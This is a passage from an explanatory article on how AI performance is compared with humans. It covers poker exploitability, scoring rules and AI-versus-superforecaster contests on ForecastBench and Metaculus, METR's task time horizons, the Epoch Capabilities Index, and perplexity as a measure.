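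Cepheus came close to this ceiling in 2015. It plays heads-up limit hold'em, a simpler game with fixed bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues say it "essentially solved" that game. The game has fewer than 10^14 decision points, few enough for researchers to calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly.

A small remaining weakness in a program hardly matters in practice. Suppose an opponent could win one thousandth of a big blind per hand from it, and the standard deviation is again 10 big blinds. The opponent would have to play about 270 million hands to have a 95% chance of being ahead, which would take about 150 years at 200 hands an hour without breaks.

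No-limit poker has more than 10^160 decision points, so nobody can calculate a program's exploitability exactly. Researchers can still search for a strategy that beats the program, and the amount it wins is a minimum for the exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues searched for profitable replies using a program's probabilities for each action. Their method won at least 3,300 mbb from each of three leading programs, including 4,020 from Slumbot. By this measure, those programs were much worse than folding every hand, which loses at most 750. The method lost at least 350 mbb to DeepStack, although a cleverer attack might beat it.

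Slumbot and Act1, another of the programs, finished within 20 mbb of each other in head-to-head play, but the best attack on Slumbot won about 700 mbb more than the best attack on Act1. A match between two programs reveals only the weaknesses they happen to exploit in each other.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a program can beat humans by more and still be further from perfect. Suppose people choose rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, and the loser of each game pays the winner $1:

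| Strategy | Average winnings against these people | Average winnings against a perfectly prepared opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | $0 | $0 |
| Always paper | $0.10 | −$1 |

Always playing paper is the better way to make money from these people, and the worst possible choice against somebody who expects it.

Brown and Sandholm saw a similar trade-off while developing Libratus. Its basic strategy lost to an earlier program by 8 mbb. When they removed actions it rarely took, it won by 18. The margins of error were 15 and 21, so the improvement could be luck, but they report that this change generally helps against programs that don't adapt. But it also makes a strategy more predictable and therefore easier to exploit. The full version of Libratus didn't use this change in the last two betting rounds, and it mostly avoided trying to exploit its opponents.

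The tests against GTO Wizard AI can miss this kind of weakness. GPT-5.3 makes a large re-raise before the shared cards appear only when it has one of its very best hands. A human who noticed could fold, but GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to individual opponents, so it doesn't take full advantage. GPT-5.3's exploitability could therefore be much higher than the 160 mbb it lost.

A program could also win more from a person than perfect play would. The most any program could win from a particular person is that person's exploitability, and winning that much would require a strategy aimed at the person's mistakes. Cepheus plays almost perfectly, but a program that had studied one player's habits could win more from that player, while being much easier for somebody else to beat.

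## Forecasting competitions between AI and expert forecasters

Forecasters compete by predicting the same events. Each forecaster states a probability, such as an 80% chance that a bill will pass by June, and a scoring rule turns it into a number after the deadline. AI systems are usually compared with a group of superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. The gap between an AI system and the group is the difference in their average scores, so its size depends on the scoring rule.

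### Scoring rules

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) defines as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses it to compare two forecasters directly:

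head-to-head score = 100 × ln(first forecaster's probability / second forecaster's probability)

Suppose A gives an event an 80% chance and B gives it 60%:

| Score | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A's Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| B's Brier score | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| A's logarithmic score | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| B's logarithmic score | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| A's head-to-head score against B | +28.8 | −69.3 |

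If the real chance is 70%, A's and B's forecasts are equally far from it. Over many such questions, both would average a Brier score of 0.22, and B would lead by only 0.7 head-to-head points per question. But A would score better on 70% of the questions.

Metaculus's peer score averages a forecaster's head-to-head scores against everyone else who answered the question. If C says 50% and the event happens, A's peer score is +37.9, B's is −5.3 and C's is −32.6. These add up to zero, so a forecaster can score higher just by entering a tournament with weaker forecasters. Metaculus normally averages peer scores over the time a question is open, but in its contests between bots and professionals it scores only the forecasts standing when the question closes.

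Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they really believe. But the two rules score confident mistakes very differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Under the logarithmic rule, their head-to-head gap is 230 points. Over 100 questions, that one mistake would lower the second forecaster's average head-to-head score by 2.3 points.

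### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and cover one-off events such as elections. A program generates dataset questions from public databases by filling in a template. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

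In a forecasting competition, nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model can't have learned them in training. Several earlier claims that AI had matched the best humans relied on old questions, where there is a serious risk that the model had already learned the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 old questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). Without a final statistical correction, which its developers didn't apply to the crowd, the system scored 0.0999. The result also failed to hold on a different set of questions.

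In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered 200 ForecastBench questions. Their median forecast was more accurate than the best of the 17 language models that Karger and colleagues tested (p < 0.001).

The AI systems that came later answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved so far, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market averaged 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. An AI system that scored 0.0600 on questions where the market scored 0.0773 would have the same adjusted score.

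In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points overall. Those systems were a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, which scored 0.102, and a system from Cassi, a company that combines the forecasts of several models.

### One gap in several units

A lead of 0.017 sounds tiny, but it can sound much larger in other units:

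| Way of stating the January gap | Size |
|---|---|
| Brier points | 0.017 |
| AI's extra error, relative to the superforecasters' 0.085 | 20% |
| AI's progress from a 50% guess (0.25) to the superforecasters | 90% of the way |
| Time at the recent rate of improvement | a little over a year |

The last figure comes from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, with the Grok preview a year later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.117 and the Grok preview improved on that by 0.015. Bastani and colleagues described the remaining gap of 0.017 as about one year of progress.

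In March 2026, the institute began reporting scores on a new scale, the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and always guessing 50% scores 50. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, converted these into Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI system's error was about 50% larger. But the Brier score squares every error, which makes the relative gap larger. On the index, the AI system was 24.2 points short of perfect and the superforecasters were 19.7 points short, a difference of only 23%.

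The index also makes progress over time hard to measure. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to how ForecastBench converts adjusted scores into the index. ForecastBench first adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, and that average had risen by more than a third. The rise also narrowed the gaps between index scores, so the superforecasters' lead over the market price shrank from 3.99 points to 3.34, even though their adjusted Brier score stayed at −0.0173.

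Stating a gap in months avoids arbitrary units, but it requires an estimate of how fast AI is improving. *AI forecasting in 2026*, written before Metaculus published its 2026 tournament results, puts the best model with a simple prompt about 16 peer points behind the professionals. It estimates that leading models gain about 0.9 points a month, so the gap is roughly 18 months. The best bots in one tournament gained 5 to 11 points from software that searches for information and combines several forecasts. That equals 6 to 12 months of progress at the same rate, so the lag depends heavily on whether the comparison uses a plain model or a specialised system. The lag in months would also grow if AI progress slowed, even if nobody's forecasts got worse.

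### The dispute over parity on ForecastBench

In early July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that AI had caught up with expert forecasters. He relied partly on conversations with the founders of forecasting start-ups, one of whom said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. Two weeks later, the institute published its own assessment, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

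The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters:

| Developer | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.14 means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 14% of the time. None of these results rules out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, because a small real difference could easily produce the same p-values.

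Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named AI entry to do so. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, but those results deserve less weight. In March, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, but Good Judgment found only one still above them in April, after more questions had resolved.

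The Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that its superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, and that the statistical method used to compare them with current AI systems becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the margins of error overlapped substantially, so the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that the ranking could change as more questions resolved.

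Good Judgment objected more strongly in *Not So Fast*, calling the institute's announcement clickbait. It argued that AI systems had kept improving for two years, while the human score came from a single exercise in July 2024. Difficulty adjustment can correct for harder questions, but it can't measure how well superforecasters would do today with better tools. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24–28%.

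The old baseline could also be unfair to AI. The adjustment for market questions assumes that market prices were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026. If AI traders have made prices more accurate, as the profits Alexander describes suggest, current systems are compared against a harder standard than the superforecasters were.

Good Judgment's second objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone, answering many questions in a short time and hardly updating their forecasts. It estimates that about eight people answered each question, whereas its own projects typically use at least 16, who discuss the question and revise their forecasts as news arrives. It also cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. So even if the institute is right, AI has matched a group of good forecasters working separately, which is a lower standard than the best that people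 can do.

The third objection is that AI systems can copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and the model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and Dominus quotes one who reasoned that the market's 36% seemed "about right".

Dominus worked out what copying is worth. In August 2026, the scores on market questions were:

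| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown in the question | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The ordinary models would have done better by copying the price exactly. But copying alone can't explain Cassi's score, since a perfect copy of the latest price would have scored about four points lower. Cassi's system does use the price. It has a language model review any forecast that differs a lot from the market, and this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

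The table also shows that the percentage size of a lead depends on the choice of zero point. Cassi's score is about 1% higher than the superforecasters' on the full index, but about 21% higher (5.7 points against 4.7) if we count only the points above what a forecaster could get by copying the price in the question.

Luck could account for that difference. Cassi's adjusted Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's system was also one of hundreds of entries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who warned that, with enough attempts, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better after he corrected for the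 number of tests.

Good Judgment has thin evidence that its forecasters can still beat markets. Its *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market and superforecasters beat it. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published the day after the November elections, reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, a prediction market. These scores assumed a winner in one undecided race. If the other candidate won it, the scores would become 0.108 and 0.130, and the superforecasters' lead would grow by almost half. Sixteen questions are too few to measure such a small lead.

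The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Until they do, contests where people and AI systems answer the same new questions are better evidence.

### Metaculus's professionals against bots

Metaculus runs forecasting contests between AI and experts. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, and 173 automated forecasting programs, or bots, answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

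Metaculus grouped the ten professionals into one team and ten bots into another. For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus picked the bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, so a bot couldn't make the team by being lucky on the questions both teams answered. This avoids one of the problems with ForecastBench, where the leading entry is the best of hundreds on the same questions that determine its rank.

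There have been six comparisons so far. The last one comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Tournament | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
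| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 99.7% |

The last column expresses each average as a ratio of probabilities. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. By spring 2026, the two probabilities were almost equal.

The summer interval is estimated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result is weaker evidence of parity even though it is slightly closer to zero. The summer result is consistent with a real lead of five points for either side. Shrinking the spring margin of error to 1.25 points would have taken about 800 questions with the same level of variation.

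The first four comparisons show no clear trend. Metaculus notes that the bots' true score could have been −15 throughout, and all four intervals include that value. The bots improved between mid-2025 and early 2026, when Metaculus held no contest against professionals, so it is unclear whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

These results make the institute's finding more credible. Metaculus's human benchmark was current, and its professionals could discuss the questions and answered the same ones as the bots. The result was still close to parity. The main remaining weakness is that the questions resolved within months. Good Judgment, which had praised Metaculus for keeping the benchmark current, pointed out that short-term questions limit the conclusions.

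### Winning most questions without being more accurate

In spring 2026, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the 99 questions. Treating each question as a game gives them a lead of about 100 Elo points. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, a split at least this uneven would happen in about one in a hundred tournaments. This lead is statistically significant, although the professionals had no significant lead in average score on the same questions.

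The two results are compatible because the bots won by more when they won. If the professionals' average win was worth 10 points, for example, the bots' average win must have been worth about 14:

0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 14.3 ≈ 1.25

Average score measures accuracy better than the number of wins, because counting wins rewards exaggeration. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and a perfect forecaster says 70% every time. A rival who always says 80% will score better whenever the event happens, and so will win 70% of the questions. That gives the rival a 147-point Elo lead over a forecaster whose expected score nobody can beat. A rival who always says 100% would win just as often, even though a single miss would make their logarithmic score infinitely bad.

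The professionals may have been right to be more confident than the bots on most questions, while the bots did better on a few surprising ones. Metaculus's results therefore don't show that the professionals exaggerated. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones, but led by 3.5 on numeric questions. The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. Whether or not the professionals exaggerated, an Elo rating based on questions won would be a poor way to track forecasting skill.

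### Individuals and teams

Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot in spring 2026. On the 99 shared questions, the professionals' peer scores averaged 22.6, while those of the ten highest-placed bots averaged 17.3. The gap between individuals was about five points, four times the gap between the teams.

Combining forecasts helps because forecasters' errors partly cancel out. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals had already seen one another's forecasts, so their individual scores include some of the benefits of teamwork, and they probably had less to gain from averaging.

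Larger teams of bots did worse because weaker members pulled the team's forecasts away from those of the best bots. In summer, the ten-bot team scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, similar to the first result from 2024. The claim that bots have reached parity is therefore true only of a small group of good ones.

The individual ranking also depends on Metaculus's use of total scores, which penalises bots that miss questions. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot, answered 71 of the 99 questions and averaged 23.2 points on them. It would have come fifth if ranked by average score, ahead of six professionals, but its margin of error was about 12 points, so its high average could easily have been luck.

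According to Wilson, only four professionals outscored every bot by summer, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine. The gap between individual professionals and bots therefore seems to have narrowed, although the change in the team score was too small to detect.

Comparing AI with a larger group of people can make AI look better. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 33rd among them, in the bottom half.

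Specialised bots have done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Cup on 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compared such standings to exhibition results and didn't treat them as proof that AI had matched the best humans.

### How uncertainty limits the lead

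Even a perfect forecaster can't predict a fair coin toss. If an event's real probability is *q* and a forecaster says *f*, the average Brier score over many such events is:

expected Brier score = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is irreducible uncertainty, which is the same for everybody. When *q* is 70%, the second term is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% or 80% has an error of 0.01, for a total of 0.22. A perfect forecaster would lead that forecaster by only 0.01, or between two and three head-to-head points.

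An AI system's forecasting lead can't exceed the human forecasters' own error, whereas a Go program that never made a losing mistake could have an unlimited Elo lead over people. The superforecasters' overall Brier score in January 2026 was 0.085, so even an AI system that knew the future couldn't have led them by more than that. The largest possible lead without knowing the future was smaller, but nobody knows by how much because nobody knows the real probabilities.

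On many questions, better forecasters can gain little. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If a price of 97% is accurate, its expected Brier score is an irreducible 0.029. Before the US interest-rate decision of September 2025, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but a correct forecast of 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.006.

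As forecasters approach the best possible score, steady progress improves their scores by less and less. Suppose an AI system's forecasts are 10 percentage points from the real probabilities, and it halves that distance every year. Its excess Brier score, the amount above the best possible score, falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 and then to about 0.0006. Each year's gain is a quarter of the previous year's, although the distance would form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A flattening curve on a forecasting leaderboard therefore doesn't show that the systems have stopped improving.

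The amount of irreducible uncertainty also depends on what forecasters can find out. An event that looks 70% likely after an hour of reading might look 95% likely after a month of research. A system that finds more information can lower that amount, so matching the superforecasters doesn't mean that AI is close to the best possible forecasts. AI and superforecasters can also miss the same things. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. AI then solved one, which doesn't by itself prove that 5% was a bad forecast, but Alexander says that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year.

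Parity may not extend to harder questions either. A conditional forecast asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock-market crash if a particular party wins an election. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

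Two forecasters with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in speed and cost. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, while the best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question. de Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. If a week means 40 hours of work, the model is about 80 times faster. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. Accuracy scores don't measure this difference in speed, which a person would face if they wanted to check all of the system's research before the outcome was known.

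## Scales for general-purpose AI systems

A language model can write code, summarise contracts and prove theorems. Most of this work involves no opponent, so researchers can't count wins or offer a handicap. They need another point of comparison, such as how well a population of people performs or how long a task takes a person.

### Percentiles of human performance

The most direct method is to rank the system among people. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), a team at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of performance on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do:

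| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" (2023) applies its performance levels to both single skills and general ability. It rates Stockfish as Superhuman at chess and ChatGPT as Emerging across a wide range of tasks.

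Percentiles can show when AI matches the best human, but not how far ahead it gets afterwards. A chess engine rated 2900 would be Superhuman, although it would score only 53% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882. Stockfish, at 3792, is also Superhuman. Both outperform 100% of humans, so they get the same rating, and no later engine can get a higher one.

The levels are also coarse just below the top. If skill follows a normal curve, going from the 99th percentile (Virtuoso) to the 99.99th (still Virtuoso) takes a larger improvement than going from the 50th (Competent) to the 90th (Expert).

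A percentile also depends on who is in the comparison group. The Claude-based bot in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup would rate as Expert among all entrants, but below Competent among forecasters who answered most of the questions. DeepMind's standard refers to skilled adults, so evaluators must decide who counts as skilled before they can assign a level.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A system's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, so it completes roughly half of the software tasks that take a professional programmer four minutes.

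Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR gets these figures. It designed 228 software tasks with automatic scoring and paid programmers to attempt them against the clock, typically about four times per task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

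log-odds of success = β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes humans, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%.

The time-horizon formula is very close to the Elo formula, with a task in place of the opponent. The logarithm of the task's length acts as the task's rating, and the logarithm of the system's horizon acts as the system's rating. Suppose a system completes half of five-hour tasks, which gives it a five-hour horizon, and 80% of one-hour tasks. Making the tasks five times shorter raises its odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, which corresponds to 241 Elo points. A factor of five is about 2.3 doublings, so each doubling of task length corresponds to about 104 points.

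METR's original method gives every system its own β, which Elo doesn't allow. One system can then have a longer 50% horizon than another but a shorter 80% horizon, so the order depends on the success rate chosen. Nguyen and Fithian found that using the same β for every system predicted results better on eleven of the twelve measures. That version is a Rasch model, which education researchers use for exam results, with the added assumption that a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans.

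#### Values and their uncertainty

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates from METR:

| System | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, or nearly four doublings. To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system usually fails, but the hardest tasks in the set took people only about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

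Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month away from their jobs to attempt one.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR released a new version of its task set in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring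 philosophical arguments. A long horizon on tasks that a computer can mark therefore doesn't imply an equally long one on tasks that require judgement.

#### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

The time horizon is a log-skill scale, and charts of it usually show every doubling as the same amount of progress. METR had assumed that task difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by allowing any rising curve. The best-fitting curve was close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that AI systems find a 30-minute task only slightly harder than a 2-minute one.

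A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian object to treating the same multiple as the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. METR's statistical model never uses release dates, so that trend can't be built into it.

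The shape of the curve matters even more for tasks far beyond the horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which tests models on a website's collection of mathematical programming problems, compares METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. Exponential decay is what would happen if a system had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But they can give very different predictions for long tasks. Here are both curves for a system that succeeds on half of five-hour tasks, using the logistic slope from the example above:

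| Task length | Logistic curve | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 87% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 25 hours | 20% | 3% |
| 50 hours | 12% | 0.1% |

Estimates of how often a system could complete a project ten times longer than its time horizon differ by a factor of more than 100.

#### Where people are on the scale

A 12-hour horizon doesn't place an AI system above or below humans, because a programmer can also do a 12-hour task, given 12 hours. METR bases a task's length only on successful human attempts, so people who failed or gave up don't affect it, and a human tested in the same way as the AI might also have a limited horizon. The formula also leaves out how long the AI system takes, so a system that finishes a 12-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that needs a day.

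Measuring against the best humans would change the time horizons but wouldn't settle this. If the best programmer were four times as fast as METR's professionals on every task, a 12-hour horizon would become a 3-hour one, but the ratio between any two systems' horizons would stay the same.

The scale can measure large improvements in AI, even beyond what one person could do in a working life, if somebody can estimate how long the tasks would take a human. It can't place a task that no human could complete, because that task has no human time. Overseers may most want to know how far an AI system surpasses humans on such tasks.

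### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks scored from 0% to 100%. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Lee notes that scores then stalled near 90%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A later model could be far better than GPT-4 but score only a few points higher.

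The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions together. A pupil who answers hard questions correctly gets a higher ability estimate than one who answers as many easy ones, and a question counts as hard if able pupils get it wrong.

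In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the AI models take the place of pupils and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ignoring the points a model could get by guessing, the formula is:

expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

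Ho and colleagues fitted this to about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, just as two chess players can have comparable ratings without having played each other. Linking the models' results requires models with mid-range scores on both the older and the newer benchmarks, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about capability. Rating KataGo through a chain of matches with other programs poses the same problem.

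The slopes make the index different from Elo. Take two invented benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150:

| Model's capability | Score if the slope is 0.1 | Score if the slope is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 73% | 95% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.8% |

The same 10-point lead corresponds to about 174 Elo points on the first benchmark and 521 on the second, so no single rate converts the index into odds.

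#### An arbitrary unit

The predicted scores stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

The original paper used a different unit. It estimated frontier progress at about 0.6 units a year, which it described as the size of the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. These models are about 13 points apart in the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

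Percentage comparisons of index scores are meaningless because Epoch chose the scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. GPT-5's score is 15% higher, but it would be 67% higher if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead.

Differences between scores are more meaningful, because they can be compared with other differences on the index. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is only about 11 points above GPT-3.5. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. However, a point may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the index, because the spacing depends on the logistic formula and on the benchmarks available.

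Small gaps can also be noise. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, but each score had an uncertainty interval about seven or eight points wide.

#### Comparing the index with people

The index doesn't include humans by default. Researchers could add a person by giving them the same benchmarks, but the result would depend heavily on whom they chose. Suppose a chemistry test and a law test both have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A chemist who scores 88% in chemistry and 12% in law performs like a model at 170 in chemistry and a model at 130 in law. A lawyer might have the opposite results. An AI system at 160 would score higher overall than either person, but lower than a team in which each took the test in their own field.

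In principle, the index can measure performance above that of any human or team if the benchmarks contain questions that the best people get wrong but whose answers somebody can check, and if the leading models still fail some of them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it better in general, and that few benchmarks are as complicated as real work.

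*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index. A model can therefore have a record score and still fall short of one organisation's ordinary staff, so it would be a mistake to treat any particular score on the index as human level.

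### Perplexity

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in an enormous amount of text. Later training includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for outputs that score well, such as working code. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text.

If the model gave probability *p* to each token that actually came next, then:

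loss = −average of ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the logarithmic score from forecasting competitions with its sign reversed, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed compression as a common measure for AI companies. He argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. A predictor is also a compressor, because a token to which it assigns probability *p* can be stored in −log₂ *p* bits. On this view, better compression underlies progress in AI, and measuring it gives a simpler picture than a collection of tests.

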